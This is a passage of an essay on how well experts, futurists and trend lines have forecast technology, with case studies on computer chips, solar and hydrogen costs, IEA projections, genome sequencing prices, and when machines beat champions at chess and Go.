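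It is also unclear how many of the analysts were practitioners in the subjects they forecast. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl noted that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. A project on infectious diseases matched experts to its subject more closely. According to IFP, experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts across 217 questions, and experts who also had forecasting experience were the most accurate. This result and the near tie on the Forecasting Research Institute's 38 questions suggest that skilled generalists have at most a small advantage over practitioners, and that practitioners can learn much of the generalists' skill.

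### Futurists and engineers

Tetlock's experts mostly forecast politics and economics. In technology, deep knowledge of the field may help more.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts by extending exponential trends, has a reputation for being right 86% of the time. Under a strict standard that counts only predictions that came true as written and on time, he got 4 of the 59 on Wikipedia's list right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku drew on interviews with more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions*, and about 3% of the predictions in roughly the first half of the book came true. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, was right on 50% of a set of predictions he made about computing in 2004, by the same standard.

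In the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders wrote memos predicting that the web browser would become a platform for other software and might become more important than Windows. The memos gave too few dates for their forecasts to be scored, but their general picture was very accurate.

Computer chips show what an insider can see in a trend that an outsider might miss. Around 2000, Kurzweil plotted the progress of computing, fitted a line that bent upwards, and concluded that exponential growth was itself speeding up. Part of the bend came from one very old data point, from before silicon chips. The years just before 2000 also seemed to support his conclusion, because chipmakers had been beating the industry's official roadmap. But engineers knew that the companies were racing one another to beat it, using methods that could not last.

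They also expected two physical changes. The first was the end of *Dennard scaling*, the relation by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. It had let engineers pack more transistors into the same area and run them faster without extra heat. Signals were also beginning to lose more time in the wires between transistors than in the transistors themselves, so faster transistors would help less. Transistors went on shrinking, but the speed of a single processor stopped rising as quickly. Undergraduate courses were already teaching students to expect this change, but no extrapolation of the series could have revealed it before it happened.

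This example is limited because the evidence for what engineers expected is mostly recollection rather than dated forecasts. The engineers were also right about the mechanism, which meant predicting less than the future of computing as a whole. Total computing power kept growing quickly because chipmakers put many processors side by side.

The comparison between futurists and insiders is even weaker, because the futurists came from an existing list, while Yegge and Microsoft's leaders were recalled from memory as people who had turned out to be right. A fair sample of insiders would include Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft when the iPhone appeared and gave it no chance of winning significant market share. Forecasters can also raise their hit rates by being cautious. Caplan won his first 23 public bets, largely by betting against people who expected something drastic.

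Other assessments of futurists are more favorable. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky commissioned Leech and Yagudin's consultancy to score the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving those out | Hit rate, counting them as wrong |
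|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Even the lower figures are far above 7%, though many of these predictions were vague, which makes them easier to score as right. Karnofsky also reports a more lenient scoring of Kurzweil. About half of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true, but his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

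Some of Kurzweil's wrong predictions were only too early. He expected telephones that translate speech to arrive in the early 2000s, and they are now ordinary. *Futurism's Track Record* describes a common pattern in which futurists judge well what will become possible but expect it too soon. Kurzweil's forecasts might therefore help a reader who wants to know whether a technology will ever work, but a reader who needs a date should be more careful with them.

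### What practitioners see, and where they go wrong

A data series records finished results, so it lags behind the work that produces them. By about 2010, people inside Google could see from internal data that most successful applications would be designed for phones first. By 2012, several of them were independently urging the company to bet heavily on deep learning. Outsiders had to wait for the products to come out. Practitioners may also know which step is holding up the rest, as chip engineers did with the wires. This knowledge doesn't guarantee a good forecast. One of Google's competitors had similar information about deep learning and failed to act on it for years.

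Knowledge of a neighbouring field is much less useful. Kaku, a physicist from outside the chip industry, saw that chipmakers would run into trouble, but he wrongly expected computers based on light, molecules or DNA to replace the microprocessor by 2020.

Practitioners' errors depend partly on their relation to the technology. People building something are prone to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long their own project will take even when they know similar projects ran late. Kahneman's curriculum team is the classic case. In AI, this error should be most common among companies forecasting their own products, and it makes their predicted dates too early.

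Workers in a field that AI is entering are not carrying out a plan of their own, so they have less reason to make that mistake. They are more likely to assume, as Litt did, that a machine has to do the job the way they do it, which leads them to predict that AI will take longer to do it than it does.

Klein's remedy for overconfident plans is the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. This draws on what practitioners know and makes it acceptable for them to voice doubts. But the Canadian exercise suggests that imagining more scenarios can make probability estimates worse, so a premortem is probably better for finding obstacles than for estimating how likely they are. The outside view is more useful for estimating those probabilities.

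Some practitioners also have a stake in the answer. IFP notes that departments that fund science have reasons to present their bets favorably, and that professional obligations can keep experts from saying what they really think. A founder raising money for an AI company benefits if investors expect results soon, and a professional whose income depends on a skill may prefer to believe that machines will take decades to learn it. Such forecasts can still be right, but they are less informative because the person might have made the same forecast whatever the evidence was.

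A practitioner's willingness to decline questions is a better sign of trustworthiness than public prominence. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes, typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence and know which colleague to ask instead. Prominence is a poor guide, since CXO Advisory reports that the more overconfident experts Tetlock studied tended to appear more in the media.

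## Who was right about the cost of solar power and of reading a genome?

Solar power and DNA sequencing are probably the two most popular examples of technologies whose costs fell much faster than experts expected. Both have long price records and dated forecasts, so we can check the claim. It mostly holds for solar, although trend lines also underestimated how fast costs would fall. For sequencing, roughly the opposite is true, because geneticists set targets in 2004 that came much closer to the outcome than a trend line would have.

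### Experts against formulas

Between 2007 and 2016, several research teams asked specialists what various energy technologies would cost in the future. In this procedure, called *expert elicitation*, the specialists give a range as well as a central estimate. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected the results and used four formulas, each a version of Moore's law or Wright's law, to forecast the same costs from past data. They then compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

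CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the only six technologies that had the data for this: solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity, alkaline electrolysers and PEM electrolysers.

The formulas did better. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges, which should have contained the outcome about nine times in ten, contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The formulas' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved. In separate forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas. Overconfidence therefore probably explains part of the experts' poor results, and a reader could have corrected for it by widening their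 ranges.

Experts and formulas also both overestimated costs, with central forecasts for 2019 that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as governments adopted new policies and markets grew. A formula fitted to earlier data could not have included that change, and the experts apparently did not foresee it either.

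Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas usually forecast better than experts. They studied few technologies, looked no more than ten years ahead, and found that some of the experts' ranges included the outcome. The six cases are also not independent, because two are wind power, two are electrolysers, and the same climate policies helped several of them. If those policies had been weaker, costs would have fallen more slowly, and the more cautious forecasts might have been more accurate.

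Other expert forecasts from the period missed in the same direction. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which predicted that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Market prices reached that level in 2024. Wind specialists surveyed in 2015 were also too cautious, but they revised their views in response to new evidence. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, they expected costs in 2050 to be almost half what the 2015 survey had predicted.

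It may matter which experts a team asks. Across five surveys of 66 solar specialists, those in private companies were modestly more optimistic about future costs than the others. People closer to manufacturing may have anticipated the fall in costs better than those who studied it.

### How modellers overrode the trend

Many official cost projections come from large computer models, known as *integrated assessment models*, rather than from interviews or simple trend lines. Climate economists use these models to find the cheapest way for the world to meet its energy needs under a given climate target, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relies on them. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between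 2010 and 2020.

On average, the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. At those rates, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 on the average projection and more than $54 on the most optimistic one, but it actually cost about $20. Other researchers had published a forecast in 2010 using plain Wright's law, and it was far more accurate than any of the teams' projections.

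Most of these models also contain Wright's law, so the teams had the better method but overrode it with extra assumptions. The most important was a *floor cost*, a level below which the cost could never fall. Way and colleagues show that solar costs have repeatedly fallen below such floors, and they know of no empirical evidence for floor costs.

The modellers had a technical reason for the floors. Their software calculates the cheapest mix of technologies, and in many models it takes future costs into account. If solar gets cheaper as the world builds more of it, the software's solution is to build an enormous amount immediately to bring the cost down. To avoid this implausible result, modellers limited how fast solar could grow or how cheap it could get. But those limits also acted as pessimistic forecasts, and all of them biased the results against solar.

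Henze (2023), in a master's thesis on these models, also blames low assumed learning rates, penalties that raised the cost of fast-growing industries, and poor coverage of some important technologies. Experts had a social reason for caution too. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Solar costs fell by almost exactly that much between 2010 and 2020, at 15% a year, so an expert who forecast this correctly in 2010 might not have been believed.

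A forecaster can have good reasons to expect a cost floor, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did for wind, but most of the floors forecast for solar seem to have lacked such reasons.

Practitioners' knowledge also helped in one important case, when solar costs stopped falling in the years before 2009 and rose for a while, partly because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected this to be temporary, and the experts were right. Someone who extrapolated from only those years would have missed the steepest fall in the technology's history.

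In the same paper, Nagy and colleagues used the trend in cost data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The world average for new large solar farms in 2020 was about 6 cents, but home systems cost more to build per kilowatt, and in many rich countries their electricity still cost more than 12 cents. The forecast was therefore too optimistic for much of the home market, though it was good for solar in general.

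### The IEA's record on solar construction

The best-known failure concerns how much solar the world would build, which depends on subsidies, electricity grids, permits, and trade policy as well as cost. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that in the main scenario of the 2018 edition, new solar construction would decline steadily to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035. The world added 553 GW in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*.

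The 2018 edition fit a pattern that had recurred for years. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how the IEA repeatedly raised its starting point to match the latest construction figures and then projected roughly flat construction from there. One such projection might be bad luck, but repeating it after several years of rapid growth is harder to excuse, because a forecaster who compared each edition with the outcome would have noticed the problem.

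The IEA replies that the *Outlook* contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast" (IEA, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). Its main scenario has traditionally shown what would happen under the policies that governments had already adopted or announced. If governments later do more for solar, more solar will be built than the scenario shows, even if the IEA's reasoning was sound.

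This is a fair point about any single edition, but it does not explain the whole record, because the IEA's shorter-range figures, which it does call forecasts, were also too low. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* found that the IEA's 2022 forecast for all renewable power was 76% above its 2020 forecast. Commercial analysts, whose customers pay for forecasts, also forecast too little solar. According to PV Tech, Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that solar installations would top out at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. BloombergNEF's highest forecast for 2021 was below the lowest figure it gave once that year was under way.

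Extending the growth trend would have predicted solar construction better than assuming a slow decline, but the error would still have been large and would have grown with time. The world added about 100 GW of solar in 2018. By Way and colleagues' figures, solar generation had grown by about 44% a year over three decades. If yearly construction had continued to grow at that rate, it would have reached nearly 1,300 GW in 2025. The actual figure was 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trend line would therefore have given about double the actual figure, while a path declining from 100 GW towards 90 GW would have given about a sixth of it.

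In the 2025 *Outlook*, solar construction averages 540 GW a year to 2035 under the Current Policies Scenario, which is less than the world built in 2025. That scenario counts only policies already in place, as pv magazine explained. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which is closer to the old main scenario, the average is about 650 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

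The flat line may also be more reasonable this time. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), China built more than 60% of the solar added in 2025, much of it in a rush before auctions replaced guaranteed prices in June. Its construction then slowed. The solar industry expected the world market to shrink by 8% in 2026. The IEA's short-range forecasts have also been better recently. In October 2025 it forecast nearly 600 GW for that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), though nine months had already passed. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reported the agency's latest forecast in November, which is for 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. That is an average of at least 600 GW a year, so the IEA does not expect a collapse.

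The same agency has done much better on other subjects. According to pv magazine's summary, a review of every *Outlook* published from 1993 to 2022 found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar were far too low. Way and colleagues also think that the IEA and the climate modellers do better on fossil fuels than on solar, wind or batteries. Assuming that next year will resemble this one causes little error for oil and coal, which change slowly, but large errors for solar within a few years.

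### When experts were too hopeful

Experts don't always underestimate progress in clean energy. Adjusting their forecasts upward would have failed for green hydrogen, which producers make by splitting water with renewable electricity. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters what green hydrogen would cost in 2024. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, alongside those for direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air with machines.

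| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic on both questions, and the experts were further off. In 2022, the best forecast for direct air capture was no change, because the world's plants were already capturing about 10,000 tonnes a year. Forecasters may have counted on the large plants that companies had announced, many of which opened late or were never built. If so, the experts repeated the builders' planning fallacy by adopting their schedules.

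Meng and colleagues found that at least one of the two electrolyser types they studied had become cheaper by 2019 than experts and formulas expected, yet hydrogen made with electrolysers was far more expensive in 2024 than forecasters thought it would be. This is partly because hydrogen producers also pay for electricity, installation and borrowed money, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the cost of electrolysers correctly and still underestimated the cost of hydrogen.

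A trend line would not have been a safe alternative, because the cost record for PEM electrolysers is short and volatile. Way and colleagues' hindcasts were less accurate for PEM electrolysers than for solar, wind or batteries, although their method gave suitably wide ranges. The 22 specialists in *Water electrolysis* also gave a wide range. They expected the cost of PEM systems to fall from $1,900 per kilowatt in 2015 to $900 in 2030, but their range for 2030 was $300 to $1,500.

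Nuclear power is a clearer case for trend lines. Its construction costs have often risen, so extending the past trend would have given a pessimistic forecast, while people planning new reactors usually expected to do better than the last ones. At the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia, the two newest reactors cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and started up seven years late. Way and colleagues add the example of carbon capture, whose costs have not declined in 50 years of commercial use, and point out that the great majority of technologies have not become cheaper over the long run. A trend modeller should therefore first check whether the technology has been improving at all, because if it hasn't, extending the trend gives no reason for optimism.

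### Why small units help

Unlike nuclear reactors, solar panels and batteries are small, nearly identical units that factories make in huge numbers. The solar capacity that the world added in 2025 amounts to about 1.2 billion panels of roughly 500 watts each, while the world has built roughly 650 nuclear power reactors since the 1950s.

Repetition lowers costs because a manufacturer can change one step, see within weeks whether it worked, and apply the improvement to millions of later units. A company building a reactor may wait ten years for the result, by which time many of its engineers have left, and the next reactor often has a different design and site. Bigger machines usually cost less per unit of output. But builders who scale up face problems that smaller units did not prepare them for, and *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* includes this lack of knowledge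 as a limit on size.

Small units also make a technology easier to forecast, because they provide more data, the random troubles of individual projects average out, and cumulative production can double many times within a few decades. For 2030, the formulas that Meng and colleagues used gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, such as solar panels, and higher costs for less modular ones, such as reactors. People have tended to forecast costs that were too high for the first group and too low for the second.

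Modularity is a matter of degree, however, and it doesn't guarantee that costs will fall. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* counts wind turbines as small-unit technologies, along with heat pumps and electric cars, though an offshore turbine can be taller than most skyscrapers. Electrolysers are also modular, but that had not made hydrogen cheap by 2024. Experts can help here because, as *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes, they seem to judge a design's complexity more reliably than its future cost.

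### Did critics write off the Human Genome Project at 1%?

Kurzweil often tells a story about the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA. About halfway through its planned 15 years, he says, scientists had finished 1% of the work, and critics concluded that the project would take 700 years. He says he replied that it was nearly done, because the amount completed was doubling every year and 1% is seven doublings from 100%.

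The arithmetic in this story is good. By the spring of 1998 the project had sequenced roughly 3% of the genome, and from there yearly doubling reaches 100% in about five years. The project declared its work complete in April 2003. (It had covered about 92% of the genome, and the repetitive remainder took until 2022.)

The part of Kurzweil's story about the experts is misleading. When the project began in 1990, its leaders planned to finish by 2005 at a cost of about $3 billion. They meant to spend the early years mapping the chromosomes and developing cheaper methods, so it was mostly by design that little of the genome had been read by the halfway point. In October 1998, with a private rival promising to finish first, they moved the target up to 2003, and they met it. Kurzweil usually doesn't name the critics in his story. Prominent objections around 1990 were about whether the project would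 take money from other research and whether most of the genome was worth reading. Some people did doubt the schedule, but the practitioners in charge had published a date that turned out to be about two years too late.

Kurzweil and the project's leaders were therefore both roughly right, but progress was uneven. Laboratories bought hundreds of faster machines in the late 1990s, and by the summer of 2000 they had a rough draft of about 90% of the genome, well ahead of what yearly doubling would have produced.

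### The price of a genome

The best record of what happened next comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute, the agency that led the American part of the project. From 2001 to 2022 it published what its large sequencing centres spent to read a human-sized genome, including labour, chemicals, and a share of the cost of the machines. The cost fell by about 35% a year, from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007.

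Then the centres switched to new machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell by more than 80% a year for four years, to about $7,700 by October 2011. It dropped suddenly again in 2015, to about $1,400 that July, and then fell much more slowly. In May 2022, the last date in the series, it was $525, an average fall of about 13% a year since July 2015.

The institute had also set dated targets, which were predictions of a kind. In 2004 it began funding new sequencing methods, aiming for a $100,000 genome within five years and a $1,000 genome within ten. The table compares those targets with simple trend lines calculated from the institute's own data. The first three lines extend the average rate at which costs fell since September 2001, and the last extends the rate since October 2007.

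| Starting from | Forecast for | Trend line | Institute's target | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | October 2009 | $1.3 million | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| October 2004 | October 2014 | $91,000 | $1,000 | $5,700 |
| October 2007 | October 2011 | $1.3 million | none | $7,700 |
| October 2011 | October 2015 | $8 | none | $1,200 |

The geneticists were far more accurate over the first five years. Their target was within about 40% of the actual cost, while the trend line was 18 times too high. Over ten years their target was too low by a factor of almost six, but the trend line was too high by a factor of 16. Whether they met the $1,000 target on time depends on whose figure is used. In January 2014 the leading manufacturer, Illumina, announced a system that it said could read a genome for $1,000, for customers who bought at least ten machines. The institute's own cost series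 did not fall below $1,000 until 2019.

A target is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast. The institute attached no probabilities to its targets, chose them partly to inspire applicants, and then paid people to meet them. Funders set many ambitious targets that are forgotten because they were never reached. Still, the institute's staff had information that the cost series lacked. Several groups already had early laboratory versions of the new methods, and the first commercial machine went on sale in 2005. In 2007 its manufacturer read the genome of James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, for about $1 million, when the same job would still have cost the institute's centres more than $7 million. The official series showed nothing unusual until the centres changed machines.

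The trend forecast for the cost of reading a genome would have been far off even with better error bars. Using data up to October 2007, Farmer and Lafond's random-walk method gives a 95% chance that the cost four years later would be within about a factor of four or five of the central forecast. The actual cost was about 1/170 of that forecast. The trend had been steady in earlier years, so the method produced a range too narrow to include such a large change.

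People who extended the trend after the plunge made the opposite mistake. At the rate of 2007 to 2011, a genome would have cost $8 by October 2015, about 150 times too low. A trend line based on the whole record since 2001 does better, giving about $185 for 2015, but it gives about 40 cents for May 2022, when the actual cost was $525. One likely reason for the slowdown is that Illumina came to sell most of the world's sequencing machines and had little competition to force its prices down. A practitioner who knew the market could have noticed that, but it is hard to say whether many did, because few people seem to have published a dated forecast of the slowdown.

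In a 2002 essay called *Son of Moore's Law*, the biologist Richard Dawkins extrapolated the cost of sequencing DNA. Using figures from the geneticist Jonathan Hodgkin, he calculated that the amount of DNA a scientist could sequence for a given sum doubled every 27 months. If that continued, he wrote, reading one person's genome would cost £100, then about $160, in 2050. Illumina announced a $200 genome in 2022, 28 years ahead of his date and, after inflation, slightly cheaper than his figure. In 2025 a competitor, Ultima Genomics, advertised an $80 genome. (Manufacturers' prices mostly cover the chemicals, so they are lower than the institute's measure would be.) Dawkins's readers in 2002 probably found a £100 genome astonishing, but he had only extended a trend covering several decades, and within six years costs were falling faster than that trend.

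### Cheap genomes and medicine

The geneticists who forecast the price of sequencing well were worse at forecasting what it would do for patients. In June 2000, when scientists announced the draft genome at the White House, the institute's director, Francis Collins, said that genetic diagnosis of diseases would arrive within ten years and that treatments might start to follow about five years later. Nicholas Wade's 2010 *New York Times* article, *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, described a study in which researchers combined 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease and tested them on 19,000 women whom doctors had followed for 12 years. The variants did not help predict who would become ill, and asking about family history worked better.

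Some of the benefits arrived later. Doctors now use sequencing to diagnose rare inherited diseases and choose treatments for some cancers, and in late 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. But common illnesses such as heart disease turned out to involve very many genes with tiny effects, along with diet, age, and chance. New treatments must also pass years of clinical trials, however cheap sequencing becomes. Collins and his colleagues understood sequencing machines well in 2000, partly because they had spent a decade improving them. Nobody had comparable experience of turning a whole genome into a treatment, and trend modellers had no series of past results to extend.

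## Who foresaw when machines would beat champions at chess and Go?

Forecasts about chess and Go are easier to check than forecasts about medicine, because a match has a winner and a date, and players' strength can be measured. One measure, the *Elo rating*, is a number that rises when a player does better than expected against rated opponents and falls when they do worse. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time, counting a draw as half a win.

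### Forecasts from before programs had a record

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They cited the speed of research and some early successes, such as a program that played a fair game of checkers (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Computers took 40 years to beat the world champion. Simon and Newell had no ratings of chess programs to extrapolate from, because no program could follow the rules of chess until 1958 (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, 1990).

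In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a chess game at a party. McCarthy bet Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Other researchers joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes reached £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the best chess program of the day, and no program won a match against him until 1989.

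Levy's judgement as a player was right about those ten years, when the programs were still far behind him, but much worse over a longer period. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction.

Strong players disagreed about how good machines would become. Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects many of their statements, including a 1963 discussion on Moscow television. Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, roughly ten years later than they did. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought that no machine could ever play better than a man. Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, but gave no date.

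### Chess forecasts in the 1980s

By the early 1980s programs were playing in human tournaments and had ratings, but their makers still disagreed widely about when one would become champion. At a 1982 computer chess championship, forecasts ranged from five years to more than 20, and some people said never. The most common answer was around 2000. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the chess program Sargon, said 15 years, which was correct. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997.

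The best poll comes from the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a computer would beat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion, reports the results from a book that Levy co-wrote. The average answer, excluding those who said never, was 2005, and the median was about 2000.

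| Made in | Forecaster | Basis | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Early successes | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1986 | Levy | Ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Levy, in the poll | Not stated | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1989 | Median of the poll | Mixed | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Ray Kurzweil | Ratings | 1998 | 1 year late |
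| 1990 | Deep Thought's builders | Speed of their next machine | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Flaws in programs | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

Levy was three years out when he extended the ratings on a graph, and 17 years out when he gave his opinion in the poll three years later. He presumably didn't believe his graph. This is only one person, but comparing his two forecasts comes close to testing the methods with the forecaster held fixed.

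Deep Thought's builders, who went on to build Deep Blue, knew the technology better than anyone, but their forecast was still too early, mainly because their next machine was late. They planned for it to examine a billion positions a second and play its first game in 1992. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second in 1997. This looks like the planning fallacy, though some people who weren't building a machine also made forecasts that were too early. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer champion within four years, according to Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990).

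Hyatt, who had written the former champion program Cray Blitz, predicted 2000 in the poll but had moved his estimate to 2010–2020 by 1993. He had spent years working on how to evaluate a pawn that has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program couldn't, and he concluded that machines needed much better chess knowledge before they could beat Kasparov.

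All these errors are measured against 1997, when Deep Blue won a single six-game match by one point. It had lost to Kasparov 4–2 the year before, and he may still have been the stronger player. Vladimir Kramnik, a later champion, drew an eight-game match with a leading program in 2002 and lost to a later version in 2006. Machines probably became clearly better than the champion between 2000 and 2006. By that standard, the poll's average of 2005 looks good, and Levy's graph looks several years too early.

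### Rebuilding the trend line

Hsu and colleagues give enough ratings to repeat the exercise from 1990. The best program reached 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought stood at 2552 in the summer of 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year in both periods. The average gain since 1966, when a program first matched the average tournament player at roughly 1500, was about 44 points a year.

The line also needs a target. Kasparov's international rating was 2800 in 1990, but the comparison that Hsu and colleagues make with his record implies about 2900. The likely reason is that they used the US federation's scale, on which ratings tended to be higher. With that target and the faster rate, the forecast is:

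$$1990+\frac{2900-2552}{50}\approx 1997$$

| Record used | Gain per year | Date if the champion is at 2800 | Date if the champion is at 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1990 | 50 points | 1995 | 1997 |
| 1966–1990 | 44 points | 1996 | 1998 |

A forecaster in 1985 would have had only the earlier ratings and a champion rated about 2700. A line rising 50 points a year from 1983 reaches 2700 in 1993, close to the 1994 shown on Levy's graph.

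There was also a reason to expect the line to continue. Programs choose moves by searching ahead, and engineers had found that each additional half-move of depth (one turn by one player) added about 200 rating points and required about six times as much computing. If computers double in speed every 18 months to two years, they become six times faster in four to five years, so programs should gain 40 to 50 points a year. Anyone who knew how depth affected ratings and computing needs could have predicted the slope from chip progress alone.

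The exercise still relies a lot on hindsight. The exact match with 1997 is partly luck, since an equally sensible choice of target moves the date by two years. The line also follows the strongest machine at any price, and IBM might not have paid for Deep Blue. Programs on ordinary desktop computers did not reach the same level until about 2006.

The evidence that the trend was steady also came later. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) charts machine ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, but he drew the chart after Deep Blue had won. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018, which nobody could have known in 1985. The best defence of the method is that Levy and Kurzweil did use it in the 1980s. Kurzweil later wrote that he had seen programs gaining about 45 points a year while the best humans stood still.

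### What people expected in Go

Go was much harder for computers than chess, because it offers far more moves and programmers had no simple way to score an unfinished position. Programs could beat leading professionals on a full-sized board only when given a handicap of extra stones at the start.

In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. A journalist asked its programmer, Rémi Coulom, when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Almost all programmers believed machines would eventually do so, but many people in the Go world weren't sure. Those who knew how strong the top professionals were tended to be the most doubtful.

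The handicaps Go programs needed to beat professionals give a rough trend. In August 2008 a program won with nine extra stones, and in March 2012 another won with four. A line through those two games reaches zero in early 2015. But Crazy Stone still needed four stones in 2014, and a line from the 2008 game to that one reaches zero in 2018. These are single games against different opponents, so neither date deserves much confidence. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, published a similar forecast in 2011. He extended the trend in programs' rankings and predicted that they would reach champion level in about four years.

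In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* the following January. The AI researchers Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in *Human vs Machine* that their field had not expected such a result for about another ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1.

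Coulom's predicted date was about eight years too late. The handicap line from 2014 gave a date two or three years too late, and Yamashita's forecast was off by about a year.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a big deal, according to *[Link] AlphaGo*, an online discussion from early 2016. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, responded to this kind of reaction that year. He argued that DeepMind had used a larger team and far more computing power than earlier Go projects, so people should be at least slightly less impressed by how sudden the result looked. He did not think it was obvious whether AlphaGo had departed from a trend that accounted for these resources.

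DeepMind's tests allow a partial check, because the company rated several versions of AlphaGo on the same scale as its rivals. During play, these versions used different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks quickly.

| Program | GPUs during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | None | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 176 | 3140 |

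The larger hardware used against Fan Hui explains only a small part of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The version that beat him was about 1,200 points ahead, and moving from one computer with eight GPUs to a large network with 176 added 250 of those points. On a single computer, AlphaGo was still about 960 points ahead, enough to win more than 99% of games.

With one GPU, however, AlphaGo was only about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone, which is closer to ordinary progress. Most of the remaining gain came from combining the new method with hardware that Crazy Stone had not been written to use. The table also leaves out the large amount of computing DeepMind used to train the networks before any game.

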